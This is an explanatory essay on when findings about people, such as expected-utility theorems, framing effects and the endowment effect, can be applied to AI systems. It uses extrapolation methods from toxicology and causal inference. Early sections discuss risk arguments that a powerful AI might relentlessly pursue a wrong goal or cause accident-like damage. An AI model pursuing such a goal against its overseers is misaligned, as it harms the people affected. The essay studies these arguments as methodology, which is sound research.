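# When findings about human and economic agents can be applied to AI systems

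## What does it mean to apply a finding about people to an AI system?

People who try to forecast the behaviour of AI systems have little direct evidence, especially about systems that don't exist yet, so they often use results about other agents. These include theorems from decision theory about ideally rational agents, decades of experiments in psychology and behavioural economics on how people actually choose, and economic theories of contracts, firms and markets. An *imported finding* is a result established about one kind of agent, the *source*, and used as evidence about another kind, the *target*.

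Two findings that have been applied to advanced AI lead to opposite conclusions. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, argued that any agent must act as if it maximised expected utility (defined below), because otherwise it will give up resources and get nothing for them. Omohundro applied this to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, whether it is built with neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Such a system would pursue its goal consistently and hard, which is a problem if the goal is wrong.

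Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, made the rival claim: he doubted that more intelligence would make a machine more single-minded. He based this partly on the observation that humans, apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, want incompatible things, change their minds and undermine their own efforts. If he is right, advanced AI may still do damage, but the damage would be more like an industrial accident than an attack by a determined opponent.

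Both claims are mainly about machines that did not yet exist, so they depend heavily on whether findings about people also hold for AI systems.

### Preference, utility and anomaly

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) treats a preference as a disposition to choose. An agent prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom pizza if it would take the pineapple when offered both, or pay a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple. In ordinary speech a preference is a feeling, but predicting choices requires only the disposition. We can therefore ask what a computer program prefers without first settling whether it wants anything.

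*Utility* is a number that represents how desirable an agent finds an outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a fruit trader for whom an apple has a utility of 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. These numbers represent the trades she would make. For example, she would give an orange for three apples but not for one. They do not measure pleasure or money, and doubling all of them would not change her behaviour.

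*Expected utility* extends this to uncertain outcomes. It is the average of the utilities an agent might end up with, each weighted by its probability. Suppose someone offers the fruit trader a gamble in exchange for one apple: a coin toss that pays one orange on heads and three plums on tails. Heads is worth 2 to her and tails 1.5, so the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. The apple is worth 1, and she should take the bet. In general, for an act *a*,

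EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*ₐ),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief that *s* is the actual one, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state.

An agent might maximise expected utility by calculating it, or it might skip the calculation and still always choose as though it had done it. Bales points out that the weaker, as-if version is enough for prediction. Omohundro's claim uses this version too, so it doesn't depend on finding a table of utilities inside a neural network. Expected utility theory is also primarily a theory of how one *ought* to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of that kind, though one with serious challengers.

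People sometimes depart from the choices that expected utility theory or standard consumer theory predicts, and a repeatable departure is called a *behavioural anomaly*. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, count a result as anomalous if it is hard to reconcile with stable preferences and rational choice, or if doing so requires implausible assumptions. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, use coffee to show why a difference in taste does not qualify. It is not an anomaly if one person likes the coffee at Joe's and another likes the coffee at Bob's, but it is one if a person says he prefers Joe's and will pay more for a cup at Bob's.

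### Three kinds of finding

Arguments about AI draw on theorems, experimental regularities and theories of institutions from the study of human and economic agents, and these do not all transfer to AI systems in the same way.

A theorem is true of whatever meets its premises. According to the theorem behind Omohundro's claim, any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory chooses as if it maximised expected utility. This holds for any bank, bee or program that satisfies the axioms, whether or not it resembles the people in some study. Whether a real agent satisfies them is a question of fact that a proof can't settle.

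When several parties bid for something of uncertain worth, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most, and so tends to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. Theorists could prove that rational bidders would avoid it, as Thaler and Imas recount, yet engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield noticed that the drilling sites they won at auction usually held disappointing amounts of oil. The proof was valid, but the oil companies did not meet its premises. Similarly, experiments on people cannot refute the theorems about expected utility, and can only show that people are not among the agents those theorems describe.

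Applying a result to an AI system requires two further steps. The first is to show that the system has the properties that the premises describe. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Katja Grace notes that arguments from avoidable loss apply only to entities with preferences that their own choices might thwart. The second is to show that a result about what rationality requires also predicts what the system will do. Bales warns in a footnote that some assumptions may be true of rationality but false as claims about what to expect from AI. The forum post *AI prediction case study 5* raises a similar difficulty for Omohundro. Even if it were proven that agents who do not maximise expected utility are open to exploitation, it would not directly follow that anything will drive an AI system to become a maximiser, so the prediction also needs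 an account of what would cause that change.

Experimenters observe how certain people behave under certain conditions, but they seldom know everything that the result depended on. Thaler (2016) describes the theories that economists build on such results as "derived from data rather than axioms". Applying a finding to a new population requires either a reason to think that whatever produced it is also at work there, or a new test.

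Researchers have begun to test whether findings about people also hold for AI systems. In surveys of human shoppers, people who find a product more useful report a stronger intention to buy it. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports the same positive and statistically significant relation in the answers of four language models, two from the GPT family and two from the LLaMA family. This is direct evidence only about that relation in those four models, and it doesn't establish the cause, since a system trained on human writing could reproduce the pattern of shoppers' answers without having anything to spend. Models that reproduce one human pattern may also fail to reproduce another. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, cites work in which simulated participants behaved like people in ultimatum games (one player proposes how to split a sum,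 and the other can accept or leave both with nothing) and in Milgram's obedience experiments. The same approach failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many independent guesses to average out near the truth. A plausible reason is that this effect depends on people making different errors, while copies of one model are likely to make similar ones.

A theory of an institution predicts what happens when agents meet under a set of rules, so it depends on both the rules and the agents. Kahneman and colleagues showed that such a theory can easily fail because of what it assumes about the agents, even when the rules barely change. They ran a series of markets among economics students at Cornell. In the first rounds the students traded tokens, and the experimenters told each student what a token was worth to him or her in cash. The price settled exactly where supply and demand crossed,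 and the number of trades was always within one of the forecast. Then the experimenters gave coffee mugs to half the students and opened the market again under nearly the same rules. Since they had assigned the 22 mugs at random, about half should have changed hands, for 11 trades. The four rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, and the median buyer would not pay more than $2.75.

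The same students in the same room behaved as market theory predicts when they traded tokens, but not when they traded mugs. The theory assumes that participants value a thing equally whether or not they own it, and the experimenters had guaranteed this for the tokens by setting their values. So anyone who uses a theory of markets to make a forecast about AI has to show both that the trading rules will be in place and that the traders, human or artificial, will be the kind the theory assumes. Similarly, an economist's model of how a firm should pay a manager whose effort it cannot observe assumes that the manager gains from the pay, could turn the job down, and is party to an agreement that a court will enforce. None of these conditions can be assumed when the manager is a language model.

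Arguments often combine these kinds of findings. Omohundro's argument centres on a theorem, but he also expected economic competitors to exploit irrational behaviour and natural selection to select against it. Those expectations depend on a theory of markets and a claim about biology, which both need their own support even if the theorem is correct.

### Four kinds of target

"AI system" can refer to at least four things. A *base language model* is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. A *model trained as an assistant* is such a network after further training, in which developers reward helpful and acceptable answers. An *agent built around a model* is a larger program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions the model selects with tools such as a browser or a payment account, and keeps notes between steps.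 A *hypothetical future system*, as Bales describes it, is roughly comparable to human beings, or better, at creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks.

A claim can be true of one of these and false of another. Suppose researchers ask an assistant about pizza in three separate conversations, and it prefers onion to pineapple in the first, pineapple to mushroom in the second, and mushroom to onion in the third. The usual argument is that an agent with circular preferences like these loses money. It pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, so it ends up with the pizza it started with and one penny less.

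Whether the model loses money depends on the system it is part of. A chat assistant will not, because it has no money and nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. An agent that uses the same model to order food from a budget, and keeps no record of its trades, will lose money if someone offers it the swaps. Adding a memory and a rule against taking back anything the agent has already traded away stops the cycle, although the model's answers to the three questions stay the same. The base model continues whatever text it receives, so it will tend to continue a script about an onion-lover with onions and one about a mushroom-lover with mushrooms. It is therefore doubtful that the base model has a preference about pizza to which the argument could apply. A future system might or might not detect the cycle and correct it, and nobody can test this yet.

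The word "irrational" is just as ambiguous. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) argue that language models can look irrational because researchers judge them by measures other than the goals of their training. The same description of a muddled investment may be a good completion when a base model is continuing a story about a muddled investor, but bad advice when an assistant gives it to a user.

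An agent made up of several parts need not choose as those parts do. Bales describes a company board whose three members each have consistent preferences, but which, voting by majority, prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. An AI agent that polls several models and follows the majority could be inconsistent in the same way, even if each model is consistent. Findings also may not carry over from one model to another. According to *From Prompts to Constructs*, what researchers find in GPT-4 need not hold in LLaMA or Claude, because differences in architecture and training can produce systems that seem similar but work differently inside.

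### The charge

*Proponents* use a given argument for serious AI risk, and *sceptics* reject it. The labels describe a person's position on that argument more than their general view of AI risk. Sohl-Dickstein, for example, is a sceptic about the single-minded superintelligence but says he worries about AI.

The charge against both camps is that they scrutinise the imported findings they dislike more severely than the ones they like. On this account, proponents accept theorems about idealised agents as a guide to real machines, but object that machines differ from people when the evidence is about human inconsistency. Sceptics question closely whether any AI system meets the theorems' axioms, but are less careful about checking whether it shares the causes of human inconsistency.

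Some objections to the evidence that AI may be incoherent also apply to arguments that it will be coherent. One commenter on the forum post *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* was not persuaded by the evidence from humans and animals, because AI comes into being in a very different way. That objection is reasonable, but it also applies to Omohundro's appeal to natural selection. A similar problem arises in measuring coherence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defined a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from random variation between runs rather than consistent bias. A critic replied, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition. That may be true, but the notion of coherence in the theorems has a similar problem because, as AI Impacts points out, any history of behaviour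 is consistent with maximising some utility function.

Sohl-Dickstein urged researchers in his field not to base their fears on clever arguments, and to look for things they could measure or prove. But his own evidence that more intelligent entities are less coherent consisted of rankings by 11 scientists he knew. He called this work a pilot and said it was suggestive at best.

Applying one finding about people to AI systems while refusing to apply another does not by itself show inconsistency. A theorem and an experiment need different support, so a careful person will ask different questions about them and may well accept one and reject the other. It would count against someone to ask a question about only one finding when the question applies equally to both.

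## When does a causal finding hold in a different population?

To apply an experimental result outside the group it came from, we have to find out which conditions it depended on and whether they hold in the new case. Toxicologists have this problem when they use results from rats to predict effects in people, and so do governments when they copy a welfare programme that worked in another city. Philosophers and statisticians have developed methods for such cases, which we can also use to ask when a finding about people holds for an AI system.

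The textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) defines *external validity* as how far an effect persists when the people, setting, treatment or outcome differ from those in the original study, and Khosrowi (2021) adopts this definition in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes *extrapolation* as using some knowledge of a causal relationship in one population to try to reach a reliable conclusion about that relationship in another. Because external validity is a property of the finding rather than something people do, a finding can hold in the target population even if nobody yet has good grounds for thinking so.

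In a review of Steel's book called *Comparative process tracing*, Russo (2009) points out that such definitions cover two different tasks: generalising from a sample to the larger population it came from, and generalising to a population nobody sampled. Drawing conclusions about all Cornell students from those who would not sell their mugs is the first task, and a larger random sample would help. Drawing conclusions about language models from those students is the second, and a larger sample of students would not help because it would still contain no language models.

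People and AI systems differ in many ways, but most of these differences may not affect whether a finding applies to both. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, counts a difference as important if it concerns one of the features that make the causal relation hold. A substance's toxicity depends on the digestive system, so differences in digestion matter to a claim about toxicity, but differences in fur do not. Similarly, the fact that language models run on silicon is a reason against applying a finding about people to them only if the finding depends on something silicon systems lack.

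### Assuming likeness by default

The easiest policy is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Steel calls this *simple induction*, and it is sometimes sensible. Reiss gives the examples of parachutes preventing serious injury and beheading killing people. These effects are so large that no difference between human populations could cancel them.

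In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, an essay on Steel's book, Trott points out that simple induction, used as a general rule, makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. Researchers new to a field know of few differences between source and target because they know little about either. Suppose one company publishes everything about how it built and trained a model, and another publishes nothing. Under simple induction, we would be better justified in applying human psychology to the secret model, because nobody could point to a relevant difference. Trott also asks why, if we know nothing either way, we should assume that source and target are alike rather than different.

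Reiss adds that what the rule permits depends on how strong a reason must be to block an inference. If any reason is enough, the rule blocks every inference, because populations always differ in some way. Requiring a compelling reason lets through many bad inferences. For example, a toxicologist who learns that a compound poisons one animal species usually has no compelling reason to think humans would respond differently. But species vary so much in what poisons them that she also lacks a good reason to think the compound would poison humans.

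### The extrapolator's circle

People extrapolate a causal finding from a source population to a target population because they cannot learn enough by studying the target directly. They can justify this with evidence that the two are alike in the respects that matter, but if getting that evidence requires detailed knowledge of the causal relationship in the target, they must already know what they wanted to infer. LaFollette and Shanks raised this problem about animal experiments in the 1990s, and Steel named it the *extrapolator's circle*.

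Khosrowi (2019) gives a minimal example in *Extrapolation of causal effects* of how checking whether a finding applies to a new population can make the original study unnecessary. Suppose X causes Y in population A through an intermediate step Z, and we want to know whether X also causes Y in population B. We could check whether the same mechanism exists in B by testing whether X affects Z and Z affects Y there. Establishing both would already show that X causes Y in B, without any evidence from A.

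A researcher checking whether a human finding applies to an AI system can easily end up measuring the effect in the system itself. For example, people show a *framing effect* when they choose differently between the same options because the wording has changed, for instance from lives saved to lives lost. To find out whether this applies to a language model, a researcher might check that the model is like people in the relevant way by giving it the same choice in both wordings. But that test already measures the model's framing effect, so the human experiments only gave her the idea for it.

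### Comparing the mechanisms stage by stage

Steel's solution is to show that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. His main case is aflatoxin, a poison from mould on spoiled food. Experiments had shown that it causes cancer in rats, but had not shown this in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of the disease. Feeding aflatoxin to volunteers would have been unethical, so toxicologists needed to know whether humans are more like rats or mice.

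Steel's method, *comparative process tracing*, begins with the mechanism in the source population. Researchers look for evidence they would expect to find if a proposed mechanism were at work, and preferably would not find otherwise. They then ask where the source and target populations are most likely to differ in ways that would affect the outcome, such as in how they metabolize a poison. Finally, they compare the two populations at a late stage that any influence on the outcome must pass through, which Steel calls a bottleneck.

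Khosrowi sets out the reasoning with a chain in which C is exposure to aflatoxin, Y is cancer and the letters between them are stages of metabolism:

C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

Suppose that rats and humans are most likely to differ at stages Z and E, and that any influence of the exposure must pass through E. If a change in exposure still produces a change at E in humans, then no difference at the earlier stages blocked that influence, so researchers don't have to examine X, A, Z and B one at a time.

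In the actual research, as Trott recounts from Steel, the first phase of metabolism was similar in mice, rats and humans, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the product very effectively, but rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells the product attached itself to DNA, and the affected cells had unusually many mutations of one type. Researchers found the same type of mutation in laboratory cultures of other cells, including human ones, and in activated cancer genes in exposed rats but not in unexposed controls. They concluded that rats were a better model for humans than mice were, without giving anyone the toxin or tracing the whole process through a human body.

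The human cells also carried more of these DNA attachments than the rat cells, so the effect in rats might be a lower limit for the effect in people. But Trott notes that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, so one would also want measurements from rat cells in a dish.

It is less clear whether the case escapes the circle, and Khosrowi notes that Reiss (2010) questioned this in a review of *Across the Boundaries*. Toxicologists already had a good deal of evidence from people, including studies in which the link between aflatoxin and liver cancer persisted after allowing for hepatitis B, and the evidence from rats strengthened it.

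The method is also limited because, as Russo explains, Steel's formal result requires the routes from cause to effect to be consonant, meaning that none of them works against the others. If they are, and the mechanism is intact in at least some members of the target population, we may infer that the cause promotes the effect there, but not how strongly. An AI agent that reasons at length before choosing could easily break the consonance condition, since reasoning might help it notice that two descriptions are equivalent but might also lead it to elaborate on whichever description it received.

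### A target that nobody has observed

Khosrowi calls the aflatoxin case *attributive* extrapolation because the effect had already occurred and the question was what caused it. Aflatoxin had been making people ill long before anyone compared their metabolism with a rat's. *Predictive* extrapolation concerns something that has not yet happened in the target. He thinks comparative process tracing does much worse at prediction, at least for researchers who rely on quantitative observational data.

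Free bed nets treated with insecticide, for example, reduce malaria in one population if people install them properly, but people in another population might use them for fishing. If nobody has ever handed out nets there, no data exist on how many recipients hang them over a bed, so no statistical analysis of existing records can show whether the mechanism is the same. Researchers could hand out some nets and watch how people use them, but that would be testing the target population directly.

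Hypothetical future AI systems are like the village without nets. Khosrowi suggests partial remedies. Researchers can test part of the mechanism separately, for example by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes, and they can ask people what they would do with a net. He warns that people may be overconfident about their own behaviour, or may misreport it if they gain by doing so. For AI, developers could test the memory or the trading rules of a planned agent before they build the rest. They could also ask a current model how it would behave with more money or more freedom. Its answer would be a prediction that needs checking, and it might copy what people write when asked the same question.

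Steel adds that an intervention can change the causal structure it acts on, which complicates extrapolation even when researchers understand the target well. He cites an irrigation project that let farmers in a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. But two crops required a quick harvest, so landowners began to rent combine harvesters, stopped hiring their poorer neighbours, and gave up the feasts and bonuses they had used to keep those neighbours loyal. A forecast based on the village's old economy would have missed this. Similarly, a company that reads about an inconsistency in its model's choices may retrain the model, after which the published description is no longer true.

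Trott reads Steel with language models in mind because he thinks many of the difficulties in research on them are really about the limits of extrapolation. He discusses extrapolation from machines to people. Cognitive scientists increasingly use language models as "model organisms" for the human mind, and he complains that this practice is discussed much more than the question of which inferences it permits. Applying findings from human experiments to AI reverses the direction of the inference but requires the same comparison between the two.

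Toxicologists could do almost anything to a rat, their source, but very little to a person, their target. With a present-day language model, the target is easier to experiment on than the human source, because a researcher with access can run the same choice thousands of times and may be able to look inside the model. Khosrowi observes that the psychological mechanisms behind economic choices are often difficult to observe even in the population where the experiment took place. For many findings about human choice, then, comparative process tracing can't begin, because nobody has a well-established chain of stages to compare. Trott himself concludes that it is very hard to extrapolate in a principled way, and that biologists and social scientists often do so, perhaps more often than not, before they have good enough grounds.

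### The parts of an extrapolation

Khosrowi's analysis separates what a person knows about the source population from what she assumes about the target. An extrapolation begins with *effect evidence*, such as a trial in which small loans made poor households better off. It then needs *assumptions* about how the two populations are related, for example that households in the new place would also invest the loans in durable goods, and that nothing there would cancel the benefit. General *background knowledge*, such as a theory of when credit helps the rural poor, can make these assumptions credible. So can *supplementary evidence* about these particular populations, such as a survey of what families in the new place would buy.

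How much support is necessary depends on the conclusion. The weakest conclusion is that an intervention that has an effect in the source population will also have some effect in the target. A stronger one is that the effect will be similar, and the strongest specifies its size after allowing for differences between the populations. Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish these conclusions. Evidence that wording influences both people and models might support the claim that some framing will affect a future system, but the claim that the system will be about as inconsistent as a person would need far more evidence.

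Khosrowi requires that the support for an extrapolation be obtainable and that it not make the original finding superfluous. A method would be useless in practice if it required researchers to map the neurons behind each choice, or to know how people would respond to something they have never experienced. He renames the circle the *extrapolator's bind* because the problem is a matter of degree. As we learn more about the target, the original finding may add less, even if it never becomes entirely superfluous.

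We can check whether a conclusion about the target depends on the original finding by supposing that the finding had been the opposite. If the conclusion would change, or if we would become much less confident of it, then it depends at least partly on the finding. For example, a forecaster might expect advanced AI to be inconsistent, and cite both human inconsistency and a large set of experiments on language models. If she would make the same forecast with the same confidence even if people were perfectly consistent, then her forecast depends on the experiments and not on the findings about people. Similarly, someone who cites the pressure of competition on human firms but would expect coherent AI anyway is not relying on the evidence about firms.

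A precise conclusion requires a lot of evidence about the target, and that evidence tends to make the source unnecessary. Vaguer conclusions need less evidence, but they are also easy to reach without the source. For example, we hardly need experiments on humans to conclude that the wording of a question sometimes affects a language model's answer. Khosrowi counts an extrapolation as successful only if it yields the kind of conclusion we wanted, the conclusion is adequately justified and accurate, and the source is still relevant to it. We can judge all of these except accuracy before we know the result in the target.

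### Adjusting for a known difference

Writers on external validity mostly list threats to it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) remark in *External Validity* that researchers look prudent when they cite a threat but invite criticism when they state an assumption. They still work out what researchers would have to assume for a result to hold in a different population.

Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment separately for each age group, and we want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, we can keep the results for each age group and change only the weights:

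P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P* for probabilities in New York, *y* is the outcome, *z* is an age group, and the sum runs over all age groups. do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to *x*, as in an experiment, rather than observing who took it. The first factor comes from the trial and the second from ordinary population records in New York, so nobody has to run a trial there.

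Pearl and Bareinboim show this assumption in a diagram because it is easy to overlook. A *causal diagram* has an arrow from each cause to its effect. A *selection diagram* adds a square node, S, that points to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. In this example, S points to age because something brings older people to New York. No S points to the outcome, which means that people of the same age are assumed to respond alike in both populations. Given a diagram, their rules show whether the unknown effect can be calculated from the trial results and observations of the target population.

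An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose an experiment finds that changing the wording of a choice shifts the answers of people who respond quickly by 40 percentage points, and those of people who deliberate by 10. In the source population 60% are quick, so the average effect is

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 points.

In another group of people only 10% are quick. If the two types respond as they did before, the effect there is

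0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 points.

Simple induction would have predicted 28, more than twice as much. So a finding can usefully carry over to a different population even when its main estimate does not.

### When the target is a different kind of system

Now suppose the target is a set of AI agents. One in ten answers immediately, and the others write out some reasoning first. If we call these two groups quick and deliberate and apply the formula, we again predict 13 points, but several of the assumptions that made this reasonable for people may be false for AI agents.

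The most obvious assumption is that each type responds as its human counterpart does. This may be false if people who deliberate restate the problem in their own words and notice that the options are the same, while agents that write out their reasoning copy the original wording and build on it. If the effect in those agents were 30 points instead of 10, the average would be 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 30 = 31. The effect would then have risen slightly, although the formula predicted that it would fall by more than half. The selection diagram should then have included an S pointing to the outcome.

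Speed may also stand for something different in a machine. A slow answer may be a sign of effort or care in a person, but of a busy server in an AI agent. Pearl and Bareinboim show why such differences matter with a version of their example in which nobody records age and the researchers use language skill instead. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers differ in skill only because they learn the language younger, and the ages are the same in both cities, the Los Angeles average applies without adjustment. If they differ in skill because they differ in age, it may not. The data on skill, treatment and outcome look the same in both cases, so researchers can choose the right calculation only if they know what causes the difference in skill.

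The original formula is also wrong if the wording affects how long an agent thinks. Some systems may think longer about questions that look serious, and a question about deaths may look more serious than the same question about survivors. The agents that are "quick" under one wording are then not the same agents that are quick under the other. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a medical equivalent, in which *z* is a biological marker that the treatment changes. The weights then have to reflect how common each value of *z* is after treatment.

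All of this still assumes that people and agents have roughly the same causal diagram. Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ. They may have different amounts of a relevant variable, such as the share of quick responders. The variable may have a different effect in each population. For example, extra lessons may help pupils in one school but hurt them in another, where classmates mock those who attend. Or one population may lack the mechanism altogether. Reweighting addresses the first difference and is useful only if the other two do not arise. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that if we have to put an S on every variable, because we have no reason to think the populations share any mechanism, nothing can carry over.

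It is hard to say how many of those nodes belong in the diagram for people and language models. A model may respond to framing because it has something like the human mechanism, or because it learned from text in which people responded to framing. In the second case, the average effect could be the same as in the first today but very different after a change in training.

Measuring the framing effect separately in the quick agents and the deliberate agents would settle the matter, but the new measurements would replace both the 40 and the 10, leaving no human number in the calculation. Khosrowi makes the same complaint about Pearl and Bareinboim's approach in general. He argues that researchers seldom know enough to assert that two populations share a diagram, and that if they did, they might often know enough to work out the effect without data from the source population. In an argument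 about AI, the diagram is probably more useful than the formula, because drawing it requires whoever makes the argument to state which mechanisms she thinks are shared.

### Starting from the target

Reiss argues that if we want to know whether something causes cancer in people, we should begin with that hypothesis and ask what evidence would bear on it. He objects to framing the problem as one of external validity, because this suggests that we must first establish a claim about some other system and then extend it to people. He blames this approach on an excessive respect for randomised experiments, which leads researchers to prefer a secure answer about the wrong population to a less secure one about the right population.

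He makes part of the case with a simple calculation. Suppose the best direct study of the target would give the hypothesis a probability of *p*. A study of the source would give the matching claim there a probability of *q*, and the probability that this claim carries over to the target is *r*. Studying the source instead is worthwhile only if *r* × *q* is greater than *p*. If *r* is 0.85, which he considers generous, and a direct study would give 0.7, then the source study has to give about 0.82 to match it.

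This looks decisive for present AI systems, because direct experiments on a language model cost little. If such an experiment gives a probability above 0.85, then with Reiss's value of *r* even a perfect study of human beings could not give one as high. Testing a particular model is therefore the better way to find out whether it is susceptible to framing.

For systems that do not exist, there is no direct study and so no *p* to compare with. Inferring from people may still be unreliable, because nobody knows *r* either, and it could be low. If *r* were 0.5, even complete certainty about people would give us at best even odds by this route. The calculation also treats the two routes as competitors, although a researcher can often use both. Khosrowi describes a case in which weak observations from the target population agree with a strong experiment elsewhere. With further evidence that the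 two populations are very similar, the experiment adds real weight to the conclusion.

Reiss still sees uses for evidence from other systems. It can suggest a hypothesis, as when animal studies led researchers to suspect that vinyl chloride causes cancer before they had evidence from people. It can also make a hypothesis more specific. Rats and mice exposed to vinyl chloride developed a very rare liver tumour, and when the same tumour appeared in exposed people, there were few other explanations.

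Human experiments could help AI researchers in this second way. If AI agents, like the Cornell students, traded tokens normally but asked far more for a mug than buyers would pay, poor arithmetic or misunderstanding the market would be unlikely to explain the gap, since either should also disrupt the token trade. Imitation of human text could still explain it.

Evidence from one population can also directly support a hypothesis about another, given what Reiss calls a bridge principle. For example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer states that every known human carcinogen that has been adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. So if a substance causes cancer in people, we should expect a positive result in some animal, and finding one supports the hypothesis that the substance causes cancer in people. Reiss says this reasoning does not require judging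 the animal to be a good model of a human being. He adds that such support does not by itself justify believing the hypothesis, because other explanations remain possible.

But a bridge principle is a claim about how source and target are related, and toxicologists could only establish theirs by testing many substances in both. There is no comparable record for people and advanced AI. The agency can also go further and classify a substance as probably carcinogenic when the evidence from people is inadequate, provided that the evidence from animals is sufficient and there is strong evidence that the mechanism also operates in humans. Reiss accepts that animal evidence then helps to justify the conclusion, though he finds such upgrades very rare. They require the same evidence about mechanisms that Steel wanted to collect.

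His objection is therefore strongest against arguments that treat a well-established finding about people as true of AI until someone refutes it. It is much weaker against the demand for evidence that source and target are alike. Someone who uses a human finding only to decide which experiment to run on a model doesn't need that evidence. But anyone who uses the finding as a reason to believe something about a system that nobody can test yet does need it, and has to explain why whatever produced the finding in people would also be at work in that system.

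## What makes an analogy between two kinds of agent a good argument?

When nobody can test an AI system or trace the mechanism in it stage by stage, arguments from people to that system usually rely on similarity. People and the system are alike in some ways, so we expect them to be alike in another. Philosophers have long tried to explain when this kind of reasoning works, and their accounts apply to mathematical results as well as causal ones.

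The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an *analogical argument*. A source S is similar to a target T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q. Therefore T also has Q, or something similar to it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and bad analogies have the same form as good ones.

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used an argument of this form to suggest that it was "not unreasonable" to think other planets might be home to living creatures. He noted that, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, get light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons.

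The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of such an argument in 1921. The *positive analogy* is the set of known similarities. The *negative analogy* is the set of known differences, such as Mars's greater distance from the sun. The *neutral analogy* is the set of properties that we know the source has but don't yet know whether the target has. Supporting life was one of these, and Reid was trying to settle whether Mars does.

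Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out analogies in a table with a column for each side:

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on an axis | turns on an axis |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | may support life (inferred) |

*Horizontal relations* are the similarities and differences between an item in one column and its counterpart in the other. *Vertical relations* hold between items in the same column. If having a moon helps a planet support life, that is a vertical relation. Reid's horizontal relations are sound, but nothing in the table shows that moons or rotation have much to do with life. Arguments from people to language models often have the same gap. People and language models can both hold a conversation, pass examinations and give reasons for their choices, but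 these similarities help justify applying a finding about people to models only if the finding depends on one of those abilities.

### Why counting similarities fails

John Stuart Mill thought every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it is irrelevant. If two things share nine of ten known properties, and we know a good deal about both, he would put the probability that they share any other property at 0.9.

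It is hard to judge an analogy by counting similarities and differences, because properties don't come in a fixed number. If a person and a language model can both write English, French and German, that could count as one similarity or three. The known properties are also not a random sample, because people who present an analogy tend to list similarities and people who attack it tend to list differences.

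A deeper problem is that some similarities are irrelevant, however many there are. The philosopher Peter Achinstein compared swans of the same colour with line segments that are congruent, meaning equal in length. "Has the same colour as" and "is congruent with" share three logical properties: everything has the relation to itself; if A has it to B, then B has it to A; and if A has it to B and B has it to C, then A has it to C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too, because the shared properties have nothing to do with why swans gather.

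### Causes and structure

Hesse proposed three conditions to exclude such cases. The first, *material analogy*, is that the source and target share observable similarities that people could recognise before they had a theory of either, as they did with echoes and reflections of light. The second, the *causal condition*, is that the vertical relations in the source are causal and there is no compelling reason to deny that similar ones hold in the target. The third, the *no-essential-difference condition*, is that the target must not be known to lack any of the source's essential properties or causal relations.

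Physicists once explained heat conduction by analogy with fluid flow. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, but Joule and others later showed that heat is not conserved, because it can turn into work. Hesse concluded that the analogy was no longer acceptable.

Her conditions improve on counting similarities, but the encyclopedia argues that all three are too strict. Mathematicians use analogies that involve neither observable similarities nor causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory in twelve respects, including its colour, its crooked path and its noise. Nobody knew of a causal connection between these properties and the attraction to points, but they had occurred together in the laboratory, and that was a good enough reason to do the experiment Franklin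 asked for. Whether a difference is essential also depends on the conclusion. A language model's lack of a body is an essential difference if we want to apply a finding about hunger to it, but probably not if the finding is about errors in long division.

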